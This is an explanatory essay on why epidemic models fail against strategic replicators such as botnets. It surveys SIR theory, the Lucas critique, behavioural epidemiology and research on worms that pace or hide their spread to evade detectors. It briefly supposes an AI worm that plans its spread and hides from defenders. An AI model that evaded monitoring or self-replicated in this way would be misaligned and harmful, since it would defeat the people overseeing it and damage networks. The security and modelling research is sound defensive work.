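# Strategic replicators and the limits of epidemic models

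## What epidemic models assume about the thing that spreads

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself that can also copy themselves, such as a virus, a population of rabbits or a computer worm. For about a century, epidemiologists and ecologists have used mathematical models to forecast how replicators spread and how much effort it takes to get rid of them. Health agencies use these models to set vaccination targets, and conservation agencies use them to judge whether they can clear an island of rats. The models treat the replicator as blind, meaning that the rates at which it spreads do not depend on the plans of the defender, who is whoever is trying to slow, contain or eradicate it.

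Some replicators are strategic rather than blind in this sense. They, or their operators, choose their behaviour based on what they expect the defender to do. For example, criminals who run a network of infected computers can read the same security bulletins as the people trying to shut it down. Whether a strategic replicator undermines a forecast depends on how the model produced the forecast.

### The SIR and SIS models

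In *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (1927), Kermack and McKendrick showed that an epidemic can end while many susceptible people remain and the germ is unchanged. Common explanations at the time were that the disease had run out of people to infect or that the germ had lost its virulence. The SIR model in today's textbooks comes from their simplest case, in which the rates of infection and removal are constant.

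The SIR model sorts a population into three groups: the susceptible (a fraction s), the infected (i) and the recovered or otherwise removed (r), who cannot catch the infection again. Two rates govern the traffic between them. The transmission rate b is the average number of contacts per day, per infected host, that are close enough to pass the infection on. The removal rate g is the share of infected hosts that recover, die, or are otherwise out of action each day, so that an infection lasts 1/g days on average. The equations are

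ds/dt = −b·s·i

di/dt = b·s·i − g·i

dr/dt = g·i

The infected fraction grows as long as b·s is larger than g. The ratio of the two is the reproduction number, R = (b/g)·s, the average number of new infections that one infection causes under present conditions. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and R is close to R0 = b/g. *The Mathematics of Infectious Diseases* (Hethcote, 2000) reviews the threshold results that follow. If R is above 1, infections rise to a peak and then fall; if it is 1 or less, they only fall. To hold R below 1, immunisation must keep the susceptible share below 1/R0, so the immune share must exceed 1 − 1/R0.

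Suppose b = 0.3 and g = 0.1 per day. Then R0 is 3, the average infection lasts ten days, and the defender must immunise just over two-thirds of the population to prevent an outbreak. The defender can also raise g, the removal rate. Once g exceeds 0.3 per day, which means finding and isolating the average case within about three and a third days, R0 falls below 1 and the outbreak ends without any immunisation.

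*On COVID-19 Modelling* points out that the 67% immunity target applies before an outbreak. An epidemic already under way does not stop there. With R0 = 3 and no intervention, infections peak when two thirds of the population have caught the disease, but 30% of the population are still infected at that point and go on infecting others at a declining rate. By the end, about 94% have had the disease.

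Some infections leave no immunity behind. *Three Basic Epidemiological Models* (Hethcote, 1989) gives gonorrhea as an example. A computer is in the same position if someone removes a worm without repairing the flaw that let it in. Hosts go from susceptible to infected and back to susceptible, hence the name SIS. The threshold is the same, but above it the infection settles at a constant level instead of burning out. That level is again 1 − 1/R0, so in the illustration two thirds of all hosts would be infected at any given time.

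### Populations that grow back

Ecologists reach a similar result by another road. In the logistic model a population of N animals grows at a rate r·N·(1 − N/K), where r is the growth rate per head when animals are few and K is the carrying capacity, the number the habitat can support. Growth per head is fastest when the population is small, because the survivors have the food and the nest sites to themselves. (The SIS model is in fact a logistic model: the infected fraction grows at b − g when infections are rare and levels off at 1 − 1/R0.)

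Suppose an island holds 1,000 animals at capacity, r is 0.5 per year, and trappers take 100 animals a year. The population will fall at first, then level off at about 724, because a population of that size adds 100 animals a year. To eliminate it, the trappers have to take more than 125 a year, the most this population can add. If they instead remove a fixed share of the animals each year, that share has to exceed the full growth rate r.

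This is why the usual criterion for eradication covers every population density, not just the density when the campaign starts. The first condition listed in Bomford and O'Brien's *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, a feasibility study from the 1990s, is that the rate of removal must exceed the rate of increase at all population densities. Panetta and Timmins apply the same condition to plants in *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions*, and add that a programme that doesn't meet it may drag on or fail.

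The condition is hard to meet when the population is small. *Towards the genetic control of invasive species* points out that trapping, hunting and pesticides all become less effective as the target becomes scarce, which is when growth per head is highest. Bomford and O'Brien knew of no well-established introduced pest that had been eradicated from a continent, despite numerous attempts. Eradication has been more feasible on islands. *Invasive species eradication*, a 2023 review, cites a database of more than 1,550 eradication events there.

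### The assumption of fixed rates

Both kinds of model assume that b and the detection probability (the chance that a search finds a replicator that is present) stay the same when the defender's policy changes. The policy is often meant to raise g, and the models assume that g changes only by the amount the defender's effort implies and that nothing else changes in response.

The earlier illustration shows how much this matters. Suppose the defender starts checking hosts at random, at a rate of 0.5 checks per host per day, with a test that detects half of the infections it encounters. This adds 0.25 to the removal rate, for a total of 0.35, and R0 drops from 3 to 0.86, so the model predicts eradication. If the replicator becomes harder to find and the detection probability falls from 0.5 to 0.3, total removal is only 0.25, R0 is 1.2, and the infection persists. The infection would also persist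 if b rose from 0.3 to 0.45, even if the replicator became no harder to find. Neither change is large, and the original model doesn't account for either.

Epidemiologists have long allowed rates to vary in other ways. Hethcote's 1989 chapter begins by assuming that the contact rate "is fixed and does not vary seasonally", then lets it rise and fall over the year, as it does for measles when children return to school. In his SIS model, the threshold still holds when stated in terms of the average contact rate. Such variation complicates a forecast, but the school calendar does not change in response to the forecast or to a vaccination programme.

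The parameter b is the number of contacts multiplied by the chance that a contact transmits, so it depends on people's behavior as well as on the pathogen. For this reason, *Learning Epidemiology by Doing* (2021) warns against reading b or R0 as structural parameters, meaning constants that carry over from one setting to another. When people hear of an outbreak and stay at home, for instance, b falls even though the virus has not changed.

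For most pathogens, fixed rates have worked well enough. Kermack and McKendrick fitted their constant-rate curve to weekly plague deaths in Bombay between December 1905 and July 1906. They assumed, among other things, that all rats were equally susceptible and that infectivity stayed constant throughout the illness. They conceded that "none of these assumptions are strictly fulfilled", but the curve still roughly matched the deaths.

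Smallpox is better evidence because people were trying hard to stop it. Hethcote's review gives an R0 of about 5 for smallpox and 16 for measles, which means that 80% and 94% of people, respectively, must be immune. Since the measles vaccine fails in about one recipient in twenty, about 99% would need to be vaccinated against measles. The model therefore predicts that smallpox is much easier to eradicate, which fits what happened. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, while measles still circulates. Immunity was only part of the reason, as the 1989 chapter acknowledges, since health workers also isolated patients and vaccinated their contacts. More important here, the basic method Edward Jenner began using in 1796 still worked 180 years later.

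Pathogens can adapt. Tuberculosis and gonorrhea have evolved resistance to antibiotics, just as mosquitoes have to DDT. But a pathogen adapts through selection among variants that already exist or arise by chance, and selection for resistance starts only once the pressure has arrived. This gives the defender time. Suppose that one infection in a million is of a variant that the test in the illustration never detects. When testing begins, the ordinary variant shrinks by about 5% a day while the hidden one keeps growing. The hidden variant takes about 55 days to catch up, and by then the ordinary variant has fallen to about 6% of its starting level. A defender who acts when there are only a few thousand infections will probably meet no hidden variant. A replicator that can read the defender's announcement could switch every copy to the hidden form on the day testing begins, or the day before.

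### Five grades of replicator, four abilities

There are intermediate cases between a pathogen and an opponent that plans, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to another. It helps to distinguish five grades.

- A fixed replicator does the same thing whatever happens to it. A computer worm whose author has walked away is the clearest example, and the standard models describe it best.
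- An evolving replicator changes over generations, through selection. No individual copy alters its behaviour in response to the defender. Bacteria, viruses and insects under pesticide belong here.
- A learning replicator changes within a lifetime. An animal that has escaped from a trap may avoid the next one, and the change takes hours where evolution needs generations. It still depends on experience, so the first use of a new method meets an unprepared target.
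- A replicator run by human operators can change before the defender acts. The usual case is a botnet, a network of infected machines under common control. The program itself may be simple, since the operators do the thinking, and they can also make mistakes, lose interest or go to prison.
- A replicator that itself plans needs no operator. The candidate is an AI worm, a self-copying program that uses a language model to decide how to enter each new machine. Finding a way into a machine is a narrower skill than anticipating a defender, however, and a program may have the first without the second.

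Only replicators of the last two grades are strategic in the sense defined above. The boundaries between grades are not sharp. For example, a botnet whose operators have been arrested goes back to being a fixed replicator, if it keeps spreading at all.

Which part of a forecast fails depends on the replicator's combination of four abilities, not on its grade alone. Planning is choosing an action for its later effects, including its effects on the defender's actions; it allows rates to shift before a policy takes hold. Responding is changing behaviour after a countermeasure has arrived, so that b or g drifts away from the value on which the defender based the policy. Hiding lowers the detection probability, and therefore the removal rate. Coordinating means that copies share information or divide up the work. This undermines a different part of the model, the term b·s·i, which assumes that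 each infected host makes its contacts independently of the others. Copies that share information can avoid repeating each other's failed attempts, and they can all change course after the defender has caught only one of them.

A replicator can have some of these abilities without the others. Most polio infections produce no symptoms, so the virus stays very well hidden without any planning. A trap-shy animal responds and hides but may coordinate little. Planning makes the other three abilities more dangerous because a replicator that plans can choose when to use them. It can also choose to spread more slowly than it is able to, a choice blind replicators don't have.

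### The Lucas critique

Economists met the general form of this problem half a century ago. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas (1976) argued that people and firms follow the decision rules that are best for them given the policies they expect, so a change of policy changes the rules. A model fitted to their behaviour under the old policy therefore cannot predict the effects of a new one, even if its forecasts have been accurate so far.

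Lucas thought the short-term forecasts of his day were good and likely to improve, but he argued that a model's success at forecasting is no evidence that it can compare policies. Applied to replicators, his argument means that an SIR curve may predict next week's infections by a worm quite accurately and still be useless for predicting what happens after someone tries to shut the worm down.

The errors can be large. One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for business investment. Firms that expect the credit to come and go hurry to invest while it lasts, but firms that expect it to be permanent have no reason to rush. With the interest and depreciation rates Lucas used, the same credit has about seven times as large an effect when firms expect it to come and go as when they expect it to be permanent.

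Lucas also proposed a remedy, modelling the behavioural parameters as functions of the policy rule. For a replicator, b, g and the detection probability would each depend on what the defender does. Lucas thought this feasible where governments change their rules openly and people understand the change, and he concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must tell them the policy. This advice is less suitable for an adversary, who can use an announced policy to prepare for it.

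*Spatial-SIR with Network Structure and Behavior* (2021) brings the critique into epidemiology by applying it to hosts, who, unlike replicators, are citizens. Its simulations include a "naive policymaker" who sets the infection levels that trigger lockdown and reopening without considering how people and firms will adjust, a mistake that can greatly worsen the course of the epidemic.

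## Models in which people respond to an epidemic

Behavioural epidemiology studies how people change their behaviour during an epidemic and how those changes alter its course. It was the first field to let one side of an epidemic respond. *Coupled Contagion Dynamics of Fear and Disease* (2008) points out that people in the classical models go on mixing as if there were no epidemic. That assumption may be reasonable for the common cold, but it fails for AIDS, because people may take fewer sexual partners as the disease becomes more common around them.

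Some of the field's models are about the decision to vaccinate and others about everyday contact. As in the SIR model, the pathogen in these models does not act strategically.

### The vaccination game

In *Vaccination and the theory of games*, Bauch and Earn (2004) asked what happens when parents decide for themselves whether to vaccinate a child. Immune children protect the others, so the more parents vaccinate, the less any one of them gains by doing so.

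Let p be the share of children vaccinated, and π(p) the chance that an unvaccinated child eventually catches the disease at that coverage. Let r be the risk of harm from the vaccine divided by the risk of harm from the infection. A parent who vaccinates with probability P then has the expected payoff

E = −r·P − π(p)·(1 − P)

The first term is the expected harm from the vaccine and the second is the expected harm from the disease. Parents do better to vaccinate if π(p) is larger than r, and better not to if it is smaller. Coverage therefore settles at the equilibrium π(p) = r, where each parent's choice is a best response to what the others do.

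Once coverage passes the immunisation target of 1 − 1/R0, the disease dies out and π(p) is zero. Even a tiny vaccine risk is then larger than the risk of infection, so the equilibrium must lie below the target. In *Adaptive dynamics for individual payoff game-theoretic models of vaccination*, Balabanova and Duong (2024) confirm for a general class of functions π that no equilibrium reaches the target when r is above zero, though equilibrium coverage approaches it as r goes to zero.

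In an SIR model with births and deaths, π(p) = 1 − 1/(R0·(1 − p)), which gives an equilibrium coverage of 1 − 1/(R0·(1 − r)). If R0 is 3, for example, the target is 67%. If parents think the vaccine is a tenth as risky as the disease, 63% of children get it. If they think it is half as risky, 33% do, and if they think it is two thirds as risky, nobody does. Coverage of 63% is less than four percentage points below the target, but the disease stays in circulation indefinitely, and an unvaccinated child has a one in ten chance of catching it.

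Bauch and Earn also found that a rise in perceived vaccine risk tends to reduce uptake more when the pathogen is more contagious. If a scare makes the vaccine seem worse than the disease, coverage drops to zero for any pathogen, so the fall is larger where coverage was higher. With r at 0.1 before the scare, the formula gives a starting coverage of 93% for measles and 63% for a disease with an R0 of 3. Bauch and Earn add that coverage is hard to restore afterwards, even if people come to see the vaccine as much safer.

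Rodrigues, Doutor and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Vaccination Strategies and Rational Behaviour in Seasonal Epidemics*, extended Bauch and Earn's vaccination game to diseases whose transmission varies over the year. They summarise the original result as showing that voluntary vaccination cannot lead to eradication. Bauch and Earn wrote only that self-interest "might preclude" eradication, which fits the record better. Countries that leave the choice to parents have usually kept childhood diseases at very low levels or entirely absent for long periods. The game's payoff includes only medical risk, whereas real parents also care about what their doctors and neighbours expect of them.

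### Contact rates that people choose

*Adaptive human behavior in epidemiological models* (Fenichel et al., 2011) applies similar reasoning to everyday contact. People in the model choose how many contacts to make by weighing the benefits of contact against the chance of infection and the harm it could do them later.

In a one-day version, again an illustration, a share i of the population is infected, a contact with an infected person transmits with probability q, and falling ill causes a loss L. A susceptible person will add contacts until the benefit of one more falls to q·i·L, the expected loss from that contact. When infections double, this expected loss doubles too, and people make fewer contacts. Because b reflects these choices, an estimate of b from one outbreak may not hold in the next.

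Choices of this kind usually slow an epidemic, though there are exceptions. In *Heterogeneous adaptive behavioral responses may increase epidemic burden* (2022), people also look ahead and choose their contacts, but their choices can differ between groups, which can increase the total burden of disease. The decision-makers in *Adaptive social contact rates induce complex dynamics during epidemics* (2021) have out-of-date information. Infections then have a steady level above zero and, under some conditions, oscillate around it.

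### Why peaks become plateaus or waves

Other models leave out the individual's calculation and make transmission fall directly as deaths rise. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, divided the transmission rate by

1 + (δ/δc)^k

where δ is the current death rate, δc is the death rate at which people's caution halves transmission, and k sets how sharply they react. While R is above 1, deaths rise and people become more careful, which pushes R down. Once R is below 1, deaths fall, people relax, and R climbs again. It is therefore drawn towards 1 from both sides.

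The level at which deaths settle follows from setting R to 1 while nearly everyone is still susceptible:

δ = δc·(R0 − 1)^(1/k)

In one example, R0 is 3, k is 2, and caution halves transmission at 50 deaths a day in a population of 10 million. Deaths should then level off at about 71 a day. With a fatality rate of 1%, that is roughly 7,100 new infections a day, so after 100 days on the plateau another 7% of the population has had the disease. This is far below the two thirds who have had it when infections peak in the plain SIR model. Passing a peak is therefore much less reassuring than in the plain model, because most people can still catch the disease if they stop being careful.

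Waves appear when deaths lag well behind infections. People react to the epidemic as it was some weeks earlier, so they tighten and relax their precautions too late. When Weitz and colleagues lengthened the time between hospital admission and death from 7 to 28 days, the waves became larger.

Weitz and colleagues' simplest models did not match data from 17 US states. If only fear of death kept people at home, mobility should have stayed low until deaths peaked. In most states, it began to rise while deaths were still increasing; New York and Washington were the exceptions. The researchers could reproduce this pattern by adding fatigue to the models, along with lasting precautions, such as masks, that make each contact safer. These additions are plausible, but they imply that people's response to a given death rate changed within a few months.

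### Forecasts with and without the feedback

Forecasters made enough predictions during COVID-19 to test whether including people's responses in a model improves its accuracy. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) collected 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths that 61 models had submitted to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The forecasts were made between April 2020 and March 2021 for 57 locations, 1 to 20 weeks ahead. Curve-fitting and machine-learning models did better than most transmission models over the first few weeks, but worse beyond four or five weeks.

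Since such comparisons can't isolate the effect of any one feature, they then built a model called SEIRb. It is an SEIR model, which is SIR with an added stage for people who are infected but not yet infectious, and its transmission rate falls as the perceived risk of death rises. They ran it with and without this feedback from 46 starting dates in 53 locations, which gave 46,116 comparisons with actual deaths for each version. With the feedback, the model was more accurate than the median of all the models' forecasts, a benchmark that is hard to beat, and it ranked second for forecasts more than five weeks ahead. Without it, the model did worse than the median and most of the individual models. Removing the feedback reduced accuracy more than removing either of the two other features they tested, an adjustment for weather and a correction of the model's starting point to match the latest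 data.

Surprisingly, a forecast that simply repeated the latest death count beat many of the submitted models. Rahmandad and colleagues explain that R tends to move towards 1, and an epidemic with R near 1 barely changes from week to week.

The main weakness of this evidence is that SEIRb's designers built the model after the events it forecasts. Each run used only data available at its starting date, but the designers already knew that the epidemic had come in waves. Outcomes in neighbouring states were also correlated, so the tests were not all independent. The study ends before vaccines and new variants changed the course of the epidemic.

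Other comparisons found errors in the same direction. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (2021) found that the Imperial College London model, among others, substantially overestimated transmission even within the first four weeks of a forecast. It suggests this was likely because people and governments reacted.

Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, fitted one model with constant transmission and three with a behavioural response to deaths in 20 US locations between March and July 2020. Each behavioural model fitted better than the constant model in at least 18 of the 20. The constant model gave a lower R0 than the behavioural models everywhere, yet predicted that more people would eventually catch the disease. Both errors arise because the constant model leaves out people's caution. Caution slows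 the epidemic, and the constant model can fit the slower growth only with a lower R0. It can fit the later decline only if susceptible people run out, which requires a great many infections. Pant and colleagues reproduced both errors in synthetic data for which they knew the true values, and proved that for any given R0 the constant model overestimates the total number of infections. Their evidence from real locations, though, comes from fitting a completed first wave in places they selected because deaths had clearly risen and fallen.

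Epidemic forecasts can also change what they predict. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* (2020) contrasts them with weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather. If people believe a forecast of many deaths and stay at home, fewer die and the forecast looks wrong.

### Estimating a response in advance

A behavioural model requires estimates of how strongly and how quickly people react, which may be impossible to obtain early in an epidemic. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, generated 100 artificial epidemics from SEIRb and tried to recover the parameters from the first 60, 120 or 365 days of deaths. Estimates of the behavioural parameters were biased when the data covered only the first wave, even though the fitted model was the one that had generated the data and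 the death counts were accurate. People's reactions lag so far behind the risk that one wave contains little information about their reactions.

This is a serious objection to trusting the estimates, but it doesn't favour the simpler model. Leaving out the feedback means assuming that people don't react at all, which is usually a worse estimate. In the same experiments, a plain SEIR model often fitted the early data well but was badly wrong after the first peak. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan also found that small samples of data on behaviour, such as mobility, improved the early estimates considerably.

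Several groups have since looked for ways around the problem:

- Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, infer people's incentives to take precautions from hospitalisation data and issue rolling monthly forecasts.
- *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility* (2026) lets transmission respond to reported infections. The model consistently outperformed models driven by mobility data and needed no behavioural data at all.
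- *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) replaces the fitted response with a language model, which reads the state of the epidemic each week and generates the pattern of contacts for a four-week forecast.

### An AI policymaker in two simulated epidemics

In the models so far, the public responds to the disease. In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) added a defender who also responds. They prompted a small language model, GPT-5 nano, to act as the mayor of a city of one million people. Every week for a year, the mayor saw the latest case numbers, recalled some past decisions, and set business restrictions between 0 and 100%. Full restrictions cut transmission by 80%.

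People in one simulated city changed their behavior only when the mayor imposed restrictions, while people in the other also became more careful on their own as cases rose. With the parameters used, this voluntary caution alone would hold R at about 1 once cases reached 2,000 a day, as long as most people were still susceptible.

Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan compared four versions of the mayor in each city, with ten runs of each. The changes in total cases are relative to a single mayor without extra information.

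| Version of the mayor | City where only policy matters | City where the public also responds |
|---|---|---|
| Short text on feedback loops | about a third fewer | about a third fewer |
| Average of ten mayors | about a third more | slightly more |
| Average of ten mayors, with the text | about half as many | about a third fewer |

The text explained in plain language how infections, immunity and restrictions affect one another and, in the second city, how the public reacts. It led the mayor to act earlier. Averaging without the text produced restrictions that were too weak, but this did much less harm in the city where the public responded, because people there became careful even when restrictions were weak.

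The experiment used a single small model, which was given perfect case data and an accurate explanation of how its world worked, so the percentages are weak evidence about real policy. The mayor's habits are more informative. Last week's restrictions were the strongest predictor of this week's, and the mayor mostly reacted to cases after they had risen, a habit that a virus can't exploit.

### When the replicator responds instead

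The hosts in these models want to avoid infection, so their reactions mostly help the defender while the disease is common. When it becomes rare, the hosts' interests diverge from the defender's, so the vaccination game ends short of eradication and R climbs back to 1 after a wave. A replicator that responds to countermeasures works against the defender from the start.

In the previous section's illustration, b is 0.3 per day, g is 0.1, and a test detects half of the infections it encounters. If that detection probability is fixed, checking each host more than 0.4 times a day brings R0 below 1. Now suppose the replicator hides better the more often the defender checks, so that with x checks per day the detection probability is 0.5/(1 + 3x). The checks then remove 0.5x/(1 + 3x) of infections per day. This stays below 0.17 however large x becomes, and the defender needs 0.2, so no amount of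 checking with this test will eradicate the replicator. If the response is weaker, with 2 in place of 3 in the formula, eradication is possible but takes more than two checks a day, five times what the fixed-rate model predicts. Both response strengths are invented, and the real one would be hard to measure.

Lucas's two lessons apply whether people or replicators are responding. Rates depend on policy, and a model's good fit to past data is weak evidence about how it will perform under a new policy. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan's plain SEIR model shows how a good early fit can mislead even without an opponent.

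Models that ignore how hosts respond tend to predict too many infections, so a defender who relies on them will usually overprepare for the total. But if a model ignores how the replicator responds, it will tend to predict too few infections, and to predict eradication that doesn't happen. Sometimes both respond, as when computer owners install updates after hearing about a worm and its operators then rewrite it. A model that ignores both responses makes both errors, which are in opposite directions. The COVID-19 comparisons can't show which error is larger, because they measured only the human response.

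People in these models react to deaths, so the number of infections on the plateau equals the number of deaths they will tolerate divided by the fatality rate. If a disease is a tenth as deadly, ten times as many people catch it each day before the same caution sets in, at least until immunity starts to slow it. A virus does not choose its fatality rate, but if a replicator's damage can be controlled, an operator who understands the defender could keep visible damage low on purpose and meet less resistance.

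The response of a botnet's operators is also harder to estimate than the public's caution in an epidemic. The public's caution is an average over millions of people, most of whom have no reason to conceal it, and it could be observed over several waves. A botnet may have only a few operators, and they can hold back a response until they need it. Data from before that point would then contain no trace of the response, no matter how much was collected.

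## Models in which the replicator chooses how fast to spread

A worm that spreads faster reaches more machines but is also easier to detect. Each attempt to infect a new computer sends traffic across a network, and it is unusual for a machine to suddenly contact hundreds of others it has never contacted before. A worm's designer can weigh speed against the risk of detection before releasing it.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *Self-disciplinary worms and countermeasures* that most early models assumed a worm always spreads as fast as it can, although some newer worms, such as Atak, deliberately slowed down to avoid detection. They studied worms that adapt their pace in this way and so end up infecting more computers. Existing detection schemes, which look at the volume and variance of traffic, could not defend effectively against these worms. Yu and colleagues treated the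 contest as a game between the worm's author and the defender, and concluded that the defender has to combine several countermeasures, such as detection and forensic analysis.

### The best speed

One equation, again an illustration with invented numbers, captures the trade-off. While a replicator is rare, let it grow at the rate

r = b − g0 − c·b²

where b is the transmission rate, g0 is the removal that a copy faces however quietly it behaves, and c·b² is the extra removal that fast spreading provokes. Growth is highest where a little more speed adds as much removal as transmission, which happens at b = 1/(2c). With g0 = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the best speed is b = 1 and the replicator grows at 0.4 per day.

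If the defender improves detection, c rises. A model that holds b at 1 gives r = 0.9 − c and predicts eradication once c exceeds 0.9. But a replicator that re-optimises lowers b to 1/(2c) and grows at 1/(4c) − 0.1, so it dies out only when c exceeds 2.5.

| c | Best speed | Growth if b stays at 1 | Growth at the best speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | −0.6 | 0.07 |
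| 2.5 | 0.2 | −1.6 | 0 |

At c = 0.9, the defender's effort has lengthened the replicator's doubling time from less than two days to about four, which gives the defender more time to repair the flaw it exploits. The danger is that the defender will see growth fall by more than half and think the campaign is close to success, when detection still has to become almost three times as effective.

The size of the gap depends on g0, because the replicator survives until c reaches 1/(4·g0). If g0 is 0.05, the threshold is 5, and if g0 is zero, no amount of detection aimed at fast spreading will eliminate the replicator. The best speed, 1/(2c), does not depend on g0, so the replicator cannot offset a higher g0 by slowing down. With c at 0.5, it dies out once g0 exceeds 0.5 in both the fixed-rate model and the re-optimising one. Measures that remove slow-spreading copies as readily as fast-spreading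 ones, such as reinstalling every machine on a schedule, therefore have effects that are easier to forecast than those of measures that look for suspicious activity.

The gap depends even more on the shape of the penalty. The penalty in the illustration is c·b², so a replicator that halves its speed cuts the penalty to a quarter. If the penalty were c·b, slowing down would gain nothing, and with a top speed of 1 the threshold would be 0.9 in both models. If it were c·b³, the fixed-rate threshold would still be 0.9, but the re-optimising replicator would survive until c reached almost 15.

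There is some disagreement about which shape is realistic. In *Maximum Damage Battery Depletion Attack in Mobile Sensor Networks*, Khouzani and Sarkar expect the penalty to level off as speed rises, presumably because a worm that is already conspicuous loses little by becoming more so. They consider this a likely property of detection in practice but did not measure it. Such a penalty is concave, meaning each extra unit of speed adds less to it than the one before. An intermediate speed is then never best, and the gap in the illustration disappears.

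Measurements by Li and Stafford, in *Detecting Smart, Self-Propagating Internet Worms*, suggest that the penalty curve has a different shape at low speeds. They combined recorded traffic from four networks with traffic from simulated worms, and looked for the highest rate at which a worm could attempt infections with less than a 10% chance of being detected within an hour. Against their own detector, the limit was between 0.01 and 0.05 attempts per second on three of the networks. A rate of 0.02 per second is about 1,700 attempts a day. The penalty is therefore small up to some threshold and rises steeply above it, which favours slowing down. Both observations could be right if the full curve is S-shaped. A replicator would then do best either just below the threshold or at full speed, depending on how many vulnerable machines it finds per attempt.

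Li and Stafford also found that a detector's performance against ordinary worms was a poor guide to its performance against worms that adapt. One older detector was slightly more sensitive than theirs to ordinary worms on two networks, but in most cases it let evasive worms spread about 60 times faster than theirs did. On the fourth network, at least, worms designed with knowledge of the detector's settings could spread 8 to 22 times as fast as worms designed without it. Li and Stafford designed both the detector and the worms meant to evade it, and they acknowledge that better evasive worms are possible, so the real speed limits may be higher.

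### Fast first, then quiet

The equation above assumes an unlimited supply of new hosts and no deadline. In a real network, hosts run out, and an attacker may care about what the infected machines do as well as how many there are. Optimal control theory, the mathematics of choosing a course of action over a period, can account for both.

Khouzani, Sarkar and Altman (2010), in *Maximum Damage Malware Attack in Mobile Wireless Networks*, used it to find the most damaging behaviour for a worm on battery-powered devices. The network installs security patches, which protect susceptible devices and cure infected ones. The attacker controls the worm's speed through its transmission range and the rate at which it looks for new hosts. The attacker also controls the rate at which the worm kills hosts by permanently disabling them. Spreading faster drains the hosts' batteries. Killing a host does damage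 at once, but a dead host can't infect others or eavesdrop, and if the worm waits, a patch may cure the host first.

The best attack is simple. When the attacker fixes energy use in advance, the worm kills no hosts until a certain moment, then kills them at the maximum rate until the end. When the attacker varies only the energy use, the worm uses most of its energy early and never speeds up again. Khouzani and colleagues point out that a worm that seems harmless may therefore still be infecting new hosts.

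Patches in that model arrive at the same rate however conspicuous the worm is. Khouzani and Sarkar's sensor-network model drops this assumption. With s, i and d for the susceptible, infected and dead fractions and u for the worm's speed, the equations are

ds/dt = −β·u·i·s − Q(u)·s

di/dt = β·u·i·s − B(u)·i − ρ·u·i

dd/dt = ρ·u·i

Here β·u corresponds to the transmission rate b. Q(u) and B(u) are the rates at which susceptible and infected devices receive patches, and both rise with speed because the network detects a fast worm sooner. Batteries run out at the rate ρ·u. The attacker maximises a weighted sum of infected and dead devices over a fixed period, with extra weight on the totals at the end.

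Khouzani and Sarkar solve the problem with Pontryagin's maximum principle, which assigns each kind of device a value equal to the extra damage the attacker could expect from one more such device during the rest of the period. At every moment, the best speed maximises the value of new infections and dead batteries minus the value of devices lost to patching. If Q and B are concave, this difference is a convex function of speed. A convex function is highest at one end of the range of speeds, so the worm should spread either at full speed or not at all.

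Susceptible devices become scarcer over time, so spreading becomes less worthwhile. The best plan starts with what Khouzani and Sarkar call a blitz, in which the worm spreads at full speed, followed by a stealth phase, in which it stops spreading and exploits the hosts it has. If the attacker also wants many dead devices at the end, the worm finishes by running at full power again to drain the batteries. If dead devices are worth enough more to the attacker than infected ones, the worm should never slow down.

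When Q and B are convex instead, Khouzani and Sarkar's numerical solutions go through the same phases, but the transitions are gradual rather than sudden. The shape of the penalty determines whether a worm ever uses an intermediate speed, but in these examples it doesn't change the order of the phases.

In *Visibility-Aware Optimal Contagion of Malware Epidemics*, Eshghi, Sarkar and Venkatesh (2015) gave the attacker a different choice and arrived at a similar plan. Their attacker has two variants of a program. The aggressive variant infects every susceptible machine it meets, and this traffic makes it visible. The passive variant does not spread and sends no traffic. The attacker chooses which variant to distribute through a small, fixed group of machines it controls. It benefits from every infection but is penalized for visible ones.

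Here too, the best plan is for the controlled machines to distribute only the aggressive variant up to a certain time, then switch to distributing only the passive one. This remains true if the machines can also convert aggressive copies into passive ones, or if the defender restricts all traffic as visible infections increase. The faster the aggressive variant spreads, the earlier the switch should come. If the attacker can convert copies, the switch should come later, because conversion undoes some of the exposure.

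These are theorems about idealised networks in which any machine is equally likely to meet any other and the attacker knows all the parameters. The second assumption may matter less than it seems, because Khouzani and Sarkar found that errors in the attacker's estimates reduced the damage only slightly. The theorems establish what a well-informed attacker should do, which is different from what attackers have done. Eshghi and colleagues cite two real cases. Regin, complex malware discovered in 2014, had been operating since at least 2008. Stuxnet, which attacked control software used in centrifuges, began cautiously. Its designers worried that it had spread too little and released a faster, riskier variant. The variant spread beyond its target area, and defenders discovered it. Stuxnet's operators faced the trade-off in the models, but they went from slow to fast, the reverse of the optimal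 order.

### When the defender plans as well

The defender in these models follows a fixed rule, but in *A Dynamic Game Solution to Malware Attack* (Khouzani, Sarkar and Altman, 2011) both sides plan. The network chooses how fast to distribute patches and what share of incoming messages its devices accept. Accepting fewer messages slows the worm but also blocks legitimate traffic. The malware chooses only how fast to kill its hosts, so in this model the network has more influence over the speed of spread than the malware does.

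Both sides care about the same total, which one tries to minimise and the other to maximise. It adds up infected and dead devices over a fixed period, the bandwidth spent on patches, the traffic lost to restrictions, and the death toll at the end. Khouzani and colleagues proved that this game has an equilibrium, and that the network's equilibrium plan puts a ceiling on the damage whatever the malware does. (In this game neither side can do better by seeing the other's plan first, which is not true of security games in general.)

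The network's strategy is to patch at the full rate for a time and then stop. It also accepts as few messages as possible for a different length of time, then returns to normal. Some devices are still infected when patching stops, because the network minimises total cost over a few hours and further patches would by then add more to that total than they would remove. A defender who needs eradication would have to assign a much higher cost to the last infections.

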